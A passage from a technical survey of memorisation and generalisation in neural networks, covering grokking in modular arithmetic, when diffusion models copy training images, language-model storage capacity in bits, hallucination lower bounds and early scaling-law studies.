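Near the critical size, the two mechanisms should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 12 and 16 per cent of the table, and in at least six of them accuracy rose late and only to a middling level. These results are good evidence for the theory, because nobody had reported either effect before.

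Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the table. They grokked when trained on 30 to 50 per cent, and generalised immediately when trained on 60 per cent or more. The networks trained on 20 per cent may only have needed more time, since some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised fully with less data after millions of epochs.

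Too little weight decay can also prevent the jump. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. Their usual weight decay of 1 was too weak for addition modulo 53, which has fewer pairs to memorise, but a weight decay of 5 worked. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) estimates a threshold of about 0.016 for its own transformers and reports that training also fails when weight decay is too strong.

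### Is weight decay the cause?

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues did not use it in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent may also push networks toward the rule, though more weakly.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that rounding errors often explain why networks without weight decay fail to grok. After fitting the training data, a network can keep reducing its loss by multiplying all its scores by a growing factor, which leaves its answers unchanged. To turn scores into probabilities, the computer adds up their exponentials. If one term is vastly larger than the rest, the sum rounds to that term alone. The loss on that example is then exactly zero, and the network stops learning from it.

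When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without any regularisation while their weights grew. Removing the part of each update that only scales up the scores almost eliminated the delay. Replacing the separate symbol for each number with a random 14-bit string, which made the table harder to memorise, had the same effect. The delay therefore depends partly on how the experimenter presents the numbers.

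Researchers also dispute the role that the overall size of the weights plays in grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on weight size. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five differently configured networks all grokked when their weights had shrunk to about the same average size, which might suggest a threshold.

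Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by holding the overall size of the weights fixed throughout training. The networks grokked at every size tested, but each 10 per cent increase in size roughly doubled the time it took. So in these networks, smaller weights speed up grokking but are not strictly necessary for it. The effect was different in networks with a common component that rescales their internal activity, because the size of the weights then has less influence on the output.

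### How model size affects grokking

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that networks do not start to grok as soon as they are large enough to memorise their training data. They trained small transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division. They estimated a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter by training similar networks on random labels.

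The training answers for addition modulo 113 would take about 43,000 bits to store if they were random, so a network would need about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. The smallest networks that learned the task had slightly fewer parameters than this, which suggests that they learned something more compact than a list of answers. Somewhat larger networks could have memorised the answers but still generalised without delay. Delayed generalisation, known as grokking, began only at larger sizes.

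Song and Ye explain this by comparing how quickly networks memorise and generalise. Memorising gets much faster as the data take up less of a network's capacity. By one of their fits, random labels that fill half the capacity take roughly 3,000 epochs to memorise, while labels that fill a tenth of it take about 40. Larger networks also generalise sooner, but doubling the parameters only roughly halves the number of epochs needed. Networks above a certain size therefore memorise before they generalise.

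Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal correlated closely with the size at which grokking began, but was typically about 48 per cent larger. Song and Ye also predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, because the larger tables would take too long to memorise. They found exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The exact predictions are unreliable and need recalibrating for each training set-up, but the general pattern held beyond the data used to fit it.

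So in these experiments, greater capacity made networks more likely to memorise first, but did not stop them from finding the rule later.

### How far the result extends

Networks trained on modular addition provide strong evidence that a network can memorise its data and later replace the memorised answers with the true structure. The final networks pass the prediction test almost perfectly. They also pass the representation test, because their internal circles correspond to the cyclic order of the numbers, an order they had to infer from the table. The evidence on new uses is weaker, because Sager and colleagues' networks could reuse what they had learned about addition for subtraction only after further training.

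The network can discard its memorised answers because the training data contain no noise. The rule for modular addition reproduces every training answer, so the network can stop memorising them without increasing its training error. If some cells in the table were wrong, the network would have to keep memorising those cells to fit them, just as a model in benign overfitting keeps the memorised noise alongside the signal.

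Real data also contain many regularities. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to learn separate mechanisms, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, at different speeds. Modular addition produces a sharp jump in test accuracy because there is no intermediate stage between memorising and the complete rule. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression. But a late improvement in test accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has found the process that generated its data.

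A network may fail to learn even a short, exact rule. Power and colleagues trained a transformer to compute x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. It memorised the training answers but never generalised within the 100,000 steps they allowed, even when they trained it on 95 per cent of the table.

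## Diffusion models: when image generators copy and when they generalise

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Stable Diffusion and many other image generators work this way. Diffusion models usually learn to generate new images first, and start copying their training images only if training goes on for long enough. Networks that learn modular addition, by contrast, can memorise long before they generalise.

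### How denoising generates an image

The model is a neural network that learns to estimate a training image from a version with random noise added to every pixel. Training minimises the network's average squared error over many images and noise levels, from a faint grain to noise that hides the image completely.

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy image. This average is a blur when there is a lot of noise and close to a single sharp image when there is very little.

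To generate an image, the computer starts with pure noise and uses the network to estimate a clean image. It moves the noisy image slightly towards that estimate, which leaves a little less noise, and repeats this many times. The early steps determine the broad layout and the later ones add detail.

Removing noise from images is a prediction task, and a network that did it as well as possible at every noise level would generate images with exactly the same distribution as real ones (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023, *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*).

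### Why the best fit to the training data gives copies

The network trains on a finite set of images, and a different denoiser has the lowest error on that set. If the only possible originals are the training images, each equally likely, the probability that a noisy image y came from training image x is proportional to exp(−‖y − x‖²/2σ²), where ‖y − x‖ is the distance between the two images and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The best estimate of the original is the average of the training images, weighted by these probabilities. This is kernel smoothing over stored examples, with a kernel that narrows as the noise falls.

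For example, suppose each image is a single pixel, the two training images have brightness 2 and 8, and the noisy pixel has brightness 6. With a noise level of 10, the two training images are about equally likely to be the original, and the estimate is 5.1. With a noise level of 2, the estimate is 6.9, and with a noise level of 1 it is 7.99, almost exactly the brightness of the nearer training image.

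*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes a feedback loop that occurs when this denoiser generates an image. The closer the noisy image gets to one training image, the more weight the denoiser gives that training image, and the more strongly the next step pulls towards it. Once the noise is gone, the generated image is a copy of that training image.

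Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a generator that has fully memorised its training images produces only copies, so an exact fit can't be harmless as it can in regression. A diffusion model therefore generates new images only because it does not reach the minimum of its training loss. This may be because it has too few parameters, training stops early, or its architecture cannot represent the weighted average of training images that minimises the loss.

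### Two networks trained on different faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested whether a network's images depend on the particular examples it trained on. They used celebrity photographs shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels and removed near-duplicates. They trained two networks, each with 7.6 million parameters, on separate sets of the same size, and generated images from both using the same starting noise.

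| Training images per network | Images generated from the same noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies, each from the network's own training set |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training image, with some distorted regions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same new face from both networks |

As the training sets grew, the two networks' images became more similar to each other and less similar to the closest training images. When trained on 100,000 images, the networks removed noise equally well from training images and new ones. However, the two networks sometimes produced different faces from the same noise.

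In regression terms, this agreement shows that the networks have low variance, but they could still share a bias. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) found that much of the agreement comes from very simple statistics. They compared a linear denoiser, which can use only the average image and the covariances between pixels, with networks trained on separate sets of 30,000 faces. Given the same noise, the networks produced images that visibly resembled the linear denoiser's. Linear denoisers trained on separate sets agreed even more closely than the networks did, although they can only generate images from a multidimensional bell curve. When Wang and colleagues divided the faces so that the two sets had different averages or variances, the networks agreed much less.

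Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for bias directly, using artificial images for which they knew roughly how well the best possible denoiser would do. Their networks were nearly optimal on images made of smooth regions with smooth edges, but not on images of discs that varied in only five ways, because there the networks also let through wavy patterns along the edges and in the background.

In another test, they rearranged the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random order for every face. This loses no information, because anyone who knew the order could undo it, so the best possible denoiser does equally well on shuffled and ordinary faces. But the network did much worse on the shuffled ones. Its success with photographs therefore depends on a bias towards images in which neighbouring pixels are related.

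### Why copying starts later in larger datasets

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, followed networks with 4 million parameters throughout training on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copies appeared only after about 300 steps per training image, so copying would begin at around 300,000 steps with 1,000 images and 3 million with 10,000. After quality levels off and before copying begins, the network generates good new images, and this period lengthens as the dataset grows. Doubling the network's width roughly halved the number of steps needed to reach each point.

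To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a simpler network with a random first layer that never changes. Training adjusts only the second layer, as in linear regression with p random features. The network's errors then separate into independent directions, each of which training corrects at its own rate. Suppose there are n training images with d pixels each, and that p is much larger than n and n is much larger than d. Two groups of directions affect the loss:

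- About d directions describe the overall distribution of images. Training learns them at a rate roughly proportional to p/d, which does not depend on n.
- About n directions depend on which images happen to be in the training set. Training learns them at a rate roughly proportional to p/n.

The second group therefore takes about n/d times as long to learn as the first. If the dataset is large enough compared with the number of parameters, the network cannot memorise it no matter how long it trains.

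Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, give a more intuitive explanation. At low noise, the copying denoiser pulls towards each training image within a small region around it. With n training images, each region contains only one nth of the data, so the model learns each pull slowly when n is large. All the images help the model learn the smooth pattern they share. Favero et al. proved that, for a broad class of kernel methods, the time needed to learn these pulls grows at least in proportion to n.

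They found the same proportionality in image networks with about 500 million parameters and in a diffusion model for text. They also repeated the test with two separate sets of only 2,048 faces each. The networks generated nearly identical images until they began to copy their training images, and then their outputs diverged. Agreement therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the amount of data.

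### Learning a known grammar

There are no exact rules for checking whether a generated face is right, so Favero and colleagues also trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar. The grammar starts with one hidden symbol, replaces it with a pair of symbols, and does the same to each new symbol until there are eight visible tokens. Each hidden symbol can be replaced by any of four pairs. There are 16 kinds of token, and only one in every 16,384 possible strings is valid.

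Earlier theory predicted that a model would need about 4,096 training strings, or 1.6 per cent of the valid ones, to learn the whole grammar. Models trained on fewer strings produced valid ones only by copying. With 4,096 or 16,384 training strings, more than 85 per cent of the strings they generated were valid before copying began. The models learned the rules before they began to copy even though they had hundreds of millions of parameters, far more than they needed to store these datasets.

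Learning a deeper grammar, with five levels of replacement, required about 10,000 training strings. A model trained on only 1,024 learned the lowest levels, so neighbouring tokens fitted together. It never learned the highest levels, which determine whether the whole string is consistent, and its output followed those rules only when it copied training strings. Two models trained on separate sets of this size still gave very similar predictions before copying began, so models can agree while missing the same rules.

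### What changes the start of copying

Marion and Wu varied four settings on CIFAR-10. They measured image quality by the distance between the distributions of generated and real images.

| Setting increased | Range | Effect on when copying starts | Best image quality before copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Parameters | 3 million to 201 million | Sooner | Better |
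| Images per training step (batch size) | 16 to 128 | Sooner, in proportion | Worse |
| Size of each step (learning rate) | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | Later than a proportional speed-up would predict | Better |

Here, adding parameters and adding data both improved quality, but more parameters made copying start earlier and more data made it start later. The ratio of parameters to data therefore can't be all that matters, because then the two changes would also have had opposite effects on quality. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), the larger model also memorised sooner. A model with 109 million parameters showed early memorisation after 10,000 passes through its data, whereas one with 63 million was only reaching that stage after 125,000.

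Marion and Wu's result for batch size conflicts with earlier work. They found that doubling the batch size halved the number of training steps before copying began, so copying began after a fixed number of passes through the data. Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger datasets delayed copying even when every step used all the images, making each step one full pass. Favero and colleagues report that batch size barely changed the number of steps before copying began. The studies used different training algorithms and ranges of batch size, which may explain the disagreement.

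Under either rule, a larger dataset postpones copying. Marion and Wu conclude that this largely explains why practical systems seldom copy, because reaching that stage would take an impractical amount of training. At 300 steps per image, a model trained on a billion images would need 300 billion steps. This is only a rough illustration, because some training algorithms memorise in far fewer steps. Practical systems do reproduce some training images, and repetition in the dataset is one likely reason. Favero and colleagues' argument implies that an image that appears a hundred times should be memorised about a hundred times sooner.

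Marion and Wu measured quality by the distances from the generated images to the training images and to new ones. The distances to the two sets were almost the same, even after copying had begun. Both sets come from the same distribution, so a good set of copies is close to both. During training on CIFAR-10, the distances also fell, rose and fell again. Marion and Wu could not explain this pattern and did not see it on ImageNet.

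In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) measured how much a generated image reveals about which training set its model had, and this measure does detect copying. They trained models of four sizes on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet images. The measure was high while the models copied, dropped around a critical dataset size, which was larger for larger models, and then fell in inverse proportion to the number of images. Just above the critical size, the generated images were new but blurred, and they became more realistic only with more data. A model can therefore stop copying well before it has learned much of the structure of its data.

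### Recombining local patches

Early stopping explains why a network doesn't copy, but not what it generates instead. Kamb and Ganguli explained what convolutional networks generate. These networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. Such a network is local if its estimate for a pixel depends only on the surrounding patch. If it also treats patches the same way wherever they occur, its estimate doesn't depend on where in the image the patch is, except near the edges.

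Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions. Its output is still a weighted average of training data, but it calculates the weights separately for each pixel by comparing the surrounding patch with every patch in the training images. Different parts of a generated image can therefore converge on patches from different training images.

In their simplest example, the training set contains one black image and one white one. The unrestricted denoiser can generate only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the restricted denoiser can generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

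A computer can calculate this denoiser directly from the training images, without training a network. Kamb and Ganguli adjusted only the patch size at each noise level to match trained networks, then compared the denoiser's images with the networks' pixel by pixel, starting from the same noise. Across four datasets of small images, the theory typically accounted for about 90 per cent or more of the variation in the networks' outputs. For one type of network trained on faces, the best match was a version of the denoiser that also uses each pixel's position.

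So these networks behave much like a nearest-neighbour method applied to patches. Small patches recur in many images, whereas whole images almost never do, so looking up patches is much less affected by the curse of dimensionality. But the method misses structure larger than a patch. In the last stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of a shirt develop into sleeves independently. The trained networks generated shirts with three arms and trousers with three legs, and the theory predicted the same errors in the same images.

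Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other. For one such network, the patch theory accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, compared with 48 per cent for the copying denoiser. The network often produced a coherent object where the theory predicted a jumble of patches. Kamb and Ganguli do not explain how attention does this.

Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the statistics of the images rather than to the network's design. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither locality nor data statistics is enough to explain why the models generate good new images. They trained variants of a standard network on the same 1,000 faces. The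 usual design, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it, generated new and fairly realistic faces. With four shrinking stages it mostly copied, and with two it produced badly distorted faces. A narrower version of the usual design produced blurred faces, even though each pixel's estimate depended on an equally large area.

These results conflict with James Betker's view that the dataset alone determines what a generative model does. His observation that different designs produce the same images fits larger datasets better. Wang and colleagues found that a convolutional network and a transformer trained on 30,000 faces generated similar images from the same noise. More data may reduce the influence of the architecture, but Kadkhodaie and colleagues' network still did badly on shuffled faces after training on 100,000 of them.

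## How much of its training text a language model retains

The diffusion models that copied their training images had more than enough capacity to store them. Large language models, by contrast, are usually trained on far more text than they could store. To find out how much more, we have to measure both the text and the model's capacity in bits.

### Memorisation as a saving in bits

A text to which a model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, as in the compression tests of Chinchilla. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses these code lengths to separate memorisation from generalisation, by comparing the trained model with a reference model that approximates the process behind the text. If a training sentence takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 70 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised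 30 bits of it. If the sentence takes 110 bits with the trained model, that model has memorised none of it, because adding it to the reference model would not shorten the code.

The comparison with a reference model matters because a model can reproduce a text without having memorised it. One example is a training text that gives the value of 2^100, a number with 31 digits. A model that can do the arithmetic needs almost no bits to encode the answer, even if it has never seen the number. If the reference model can do the arithmetic too, the saving in bits is close to zero.

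To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits, or 11 per token. The networks had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They memorised small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.9 million parameters, for example, held about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 strings.

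These networks used half precision, which gives each parameter 16 bits of computer memory. Doubling this to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds, since networks trained with a better method might store more.

### When the text exceeds the capacity

Morris and colleagues then used deduplicated web text. As the dataset grew, memorisation rose until it roughly reached the network's capacity, and then fell. Test loss rose as the dataset's size approached that capacity and fell quickly beyond it, which is another instance of double descent. With the largest datasets, networks given the first 32 tokens of a training passage completed it no more often than they completed unseen passages, so their correct completions came from the text being predictable and not from memory.

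Part of the fall in memorisation comes from using a larger model, trained on more text, as the reference. A small network that retains a name from a passage could still score zero for that passage if it predicts the rest worse than the reference does.

Networks also retained some passages after reaching their capacity. One network with 20 million parameters, trained on 65,536 passages of mainly English text, could reproduce a Japanese passage when given only its first token. Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew text appeared in most of the passages it had memorised best. Little else in the data would have helped the network predict these passages, as with the lone photographs in Feldman's theory.

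### Three gigabytes of capacity and trillions of tokens

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At a typical four bytes per token, the text would take up about 60 terabytes. Morris and colleagues put it at about 7 terabytes, but that is less than half a byte per token, too small for raw text.

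Raw file size overstates the information in text because much of the text is predictable. After "the United States of", the word "America" adds almost no information. Test loss is a better guide because it measures the information in an unseen passage that a model can't predict from the general patterns it has learned. The scaling law Google DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla experiments predicts a test loss of about 2.8 bits per token for a model of this size trained on this much text.

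| Measure of the training text | Size in terabytes | Share that 3.6 gigabytes could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text, at four bytes per token | 60 | 1 part in 17,000 |
| Morris and colleagues' figure | 7 | 1 part in 1,900 |
| Unpredictable part, at 2.8 bits per token | 5.3 | 1 part in 1,500 |

The last row is approximate because the formula comes from different text and a different set of tokens. But the same formula implies that even a perfect predictor would leave about 2.4 bits per token, so a better model would have much the same shortage.

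Results about exact fit therefore don't carry over directly to large language models. The nearest-neighbour rule, the image classifiers and the smallest-norm regression all reached zero or nearly zero training error. A large language model is trained on most passages once or a few times and cannot store them all, so its loss on a typical training passage should be close to its loss on a new one. Morris and colleagues predict that, above about 100 training tokens per parameter, one can no longer tell from the loss on an average passage whether the model trained on it. The model in their example has nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The small gap between training and test loss is expected in such a model, but how both losses get so low still needs explaining.

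### Whole books in a model that can't store its data

A language model can hold a lot of text even if it can hold only a tiny share of its training text. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains about 280,000 bits at 2.8 bits per token, which would fill about 78,000 parameters. That is roughly a millionth of the parameters in a 70-billion-parameter model.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models for memorised passages from 200 books. They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens from each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This standard is demanding, because a model that gave each correct token a probability of 80 per cent would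 fall well short of it.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it reproduced nearly all of it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting full books almost word for word from a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

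Repetition is a likely reason that a model retains one book and not another. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested its effect by inserting passages, biographies and test questions into training text between 0 and 256 times, choosing at random which texts to repeat. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger corpus, so retention depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the corpus. The models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training.

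### Does a shortage of space force a model to learn structure?

Morris and colleagues suggest that when a model can no longer memorise examples individually, it has to share information between them, and that this leads to generalisation. Branwen's addition example shows the idea's appeal. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and each sum takes about 11 bits to store, so a table of the sums would fill about 3 million parameters. For numbers up to 999,999, the table would fill about 6 trillion parameters, while a general method would hardly grow.

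However, models can learn structure even when they have room to store their training data. Some of Song and Ye's networks learned modular division straight away, and diffusion models learned an artificial grammar.

A shortage of space is not always enough, either. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact in a dataset. The facts had the form "Paris, capital of, France", with invented names and relations. In one dataset, all the facts were random. In another, every relation was symmetric, like "sibling of", so half the facts followed from the other half. In a third, one relation followed from two others, as "grandmother of" follows from "mother of" and "parent of".

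A network that used these rules would have less to store. But when Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per training step, the networks needed the same width for all three datasets. The structured datasets needed narrower networks only when the team also tuned weight decay and how the learning rate changed during training. The structure and the pressure to save space were the same in both cases, so the training method determined whether the networks used the structure. Even the successful networks only fit their training facts in less space, which is weaker evidence that they learned a rule than correct answers about new pairs would be.

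Compression can also discard structure. A model that can't keep everything will tend to keep whatever reduces its average loss most. Suppose learning a rule of chemistry saves 5 bits each time the rule applies, but it applies only once in 10 million tokens, while learning a stock phrase saves 2 bits each time the phrase occurs, which is once in 100,000 tokens. Learning the phrase reduces the average loss 40 times as much as learning the rule. If both take up the same number of parameters and there is room for only one, the model predicts better by learning the phrase.

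A language model does not have enough space to store all of its training text, but it could still predict text well by storing a large collection of phrases, partial rules and common facts. The argument that compression forces a model to learn rules is therefore strongest for rules that apply very often and would take a lot of space to replace with a list.

### Facts that follow from no pattern

Some facts can't be compressed at all. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, each one takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits to store, whatever else the model has learned. The model can't reliably reproduce a birthday it hasn't stored.

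*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) was an influential early measurement of how many facts a language model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers, and described each person many times in different words. In a dataset of a million people, each biography contains about 55 bits of information, including the name. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, so each person took up about 27 parameters. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

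Other training text competes with useful facts for a model's capacity. When seven eighths of the training tokens were "junk", the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. When a special marker preceded the useful text, much as a web address might identify Wikipedia, the models learned on their own to prioritize that text, and the loss at 100 exposures shrank to a factor of 2.

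Basareh and colleagues found that the number of random facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width. This does not overturn the estimates above, because each name in their data had its own list of parameters, and with 49,920 facts these lists made up 99 per cent of the network. Across all their parameters, the networks stored an average of 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger datasets, close to the 2024 figure.

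| Study | Stored material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.0 to 2.2 on larger datasets |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.8 |

Capacity per parameter varies with the material, the network and the amount of training. But by any of these figures, the 8-billion-parameter model is far too small to store its training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters just to memorise all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, in 100 passes over the data. Longer training might reduce that number.

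In real text, most facts appear far less often than in these experiments. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many training documents supported the answers to quiz questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly with around ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent with around 10,000.

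The count is crude, because only a third of the documents in a sample contained enough information to answer the question. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about obscure facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents that supported certain questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many supporting documents, which is good evidence that those documents had caused the higher accuracy.

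Larger BLOOM models did better on rare facts, but they improved so slowly that performing well would have taken roughly a quadrillion parameters. This projection extends a line fitted to one family of 2022 models, so it is weak evidence of what later models need. Letting the model look up documents worked much better, because it no longer had to store the facts.

### Facts stated only once

Even with unlimited capacity, a model can't store facts that its training text doesn't contain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that this can force a good predictor to generate false statements.

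Suppose a training set contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four give Ana's, three give Ben's, and Chloe's, Dev's and Elif's appear once each. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that the other nine don't contain the same fact. This suggests that about 30 per cent of further statements would give birthdays that the training set lacks. This Good–Turing estimate uses the share of statements whose fact appears once (three out of ten), not the share of people whose birthday appears once (three out of five).

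A calibrated model assigns such unseen facts about as much total probability as they have in real text, so about 30 per cent of the statements it generates will give birthdays that were not in its training text. Nearly all of these statements will be false, because the model has no basis for choosing the right date over the 364 wrong ones.

Under Kalai and Vempala's theorem, the share of a model's statements that are false is at least the share of facts seen once in training, minus the model's miscalibration and some error terms. At 99 per cent confidence, one of these terms is 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. For birthdays the ratio is 1/364, so the term is 0.82 and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is more useful when the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, as with who ate what for lunch, where and when.

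Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that covers birthdays and allows for questions and the answer "I don't know". For N training statements, the rate of false answers is at least the share of statements that give a birthday appearing only once, minus 2/364, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and the miscalibration. If 30 million of 100 million statements give such a birthday, the first two subtracted terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would then give a false answer at least 28 per cent of the time, if the questions concern people as often as the training text mentions them.

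More data may not remove the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few facts are very common and most are rare, the share that appears exactly once often changes little as a dataset grows. One form of their bound becomes uninformative in a large enough corpus, but *Innovation* (2026) derives further lower bounds to complement it.

A model can avoid the bound by being miscalibrated. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it predicts text very badly. The first stage of training rewards prediction, so it tends to produce calibrated models. Later training can teach a model to abstain. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately making a model overconfident in facts it had learned well reduced its false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers persist after later training largely because most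 tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so guessing improves a model's score.

The bound does not apply to sums and other facts that follow from a rule, since a model that has learned the rule can work out cases it has never seen. It also does not explain why models invent references to academic papers, because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, most papers appear many times in web text. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause of these errors.

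The results of *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) fit this suggestion. The study asked 38 models for references on 24 topics and checked the titles, authors and other details of more than 8,900 references. Among 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the number of parameters and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation in accuracy. In three of the four model families, ten times as many parameters raised the accuracy score (maximum 1) by about 0.22 to 0.24. Ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08. The number of publications is an imperfect measure of how often the training text mentions each paper, because a popular topic also has more papers to retain.

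## How language-model error falls with more data and parameters

A large language model cannot store most of its training text, so its test loss depends on how well it predicts passages it has not stored. This loss falls so regularly with scale that researchers can often forecast it for a large model from the results of small ones.

### The measurements

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) was an early broad survey, carried out at Baidu using about 50 years of processor time. The researchers trained leading networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of the data, each roughly twice the size of the last. For each subset, they searched for the network size that worked best. With very little data, the networks did hardly better than guessing. With more data, error fell as a power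 of the number of examples.

The measured exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas theory had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1. For German-to-English translation the exponent was −0.128, so halving the error would take about 225 times as much data, compared with four times for an exponent of −0.5. Better network designs lowered the whole error curve but did not make it steeper.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues mainly studied transformers, with up to 1.5 billion parameters and between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When neither data nor computation limited a model, doubling its parameters cut its loss by about 5 per cent. The network's shape mattered little. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell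 roughly in step with loss on web text.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in computation should go toward a larger model. With ten times as much computation, the best model would have 5.4 times as many parameters but be trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

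Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 when computation grows tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

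### Why the two studies disagreed

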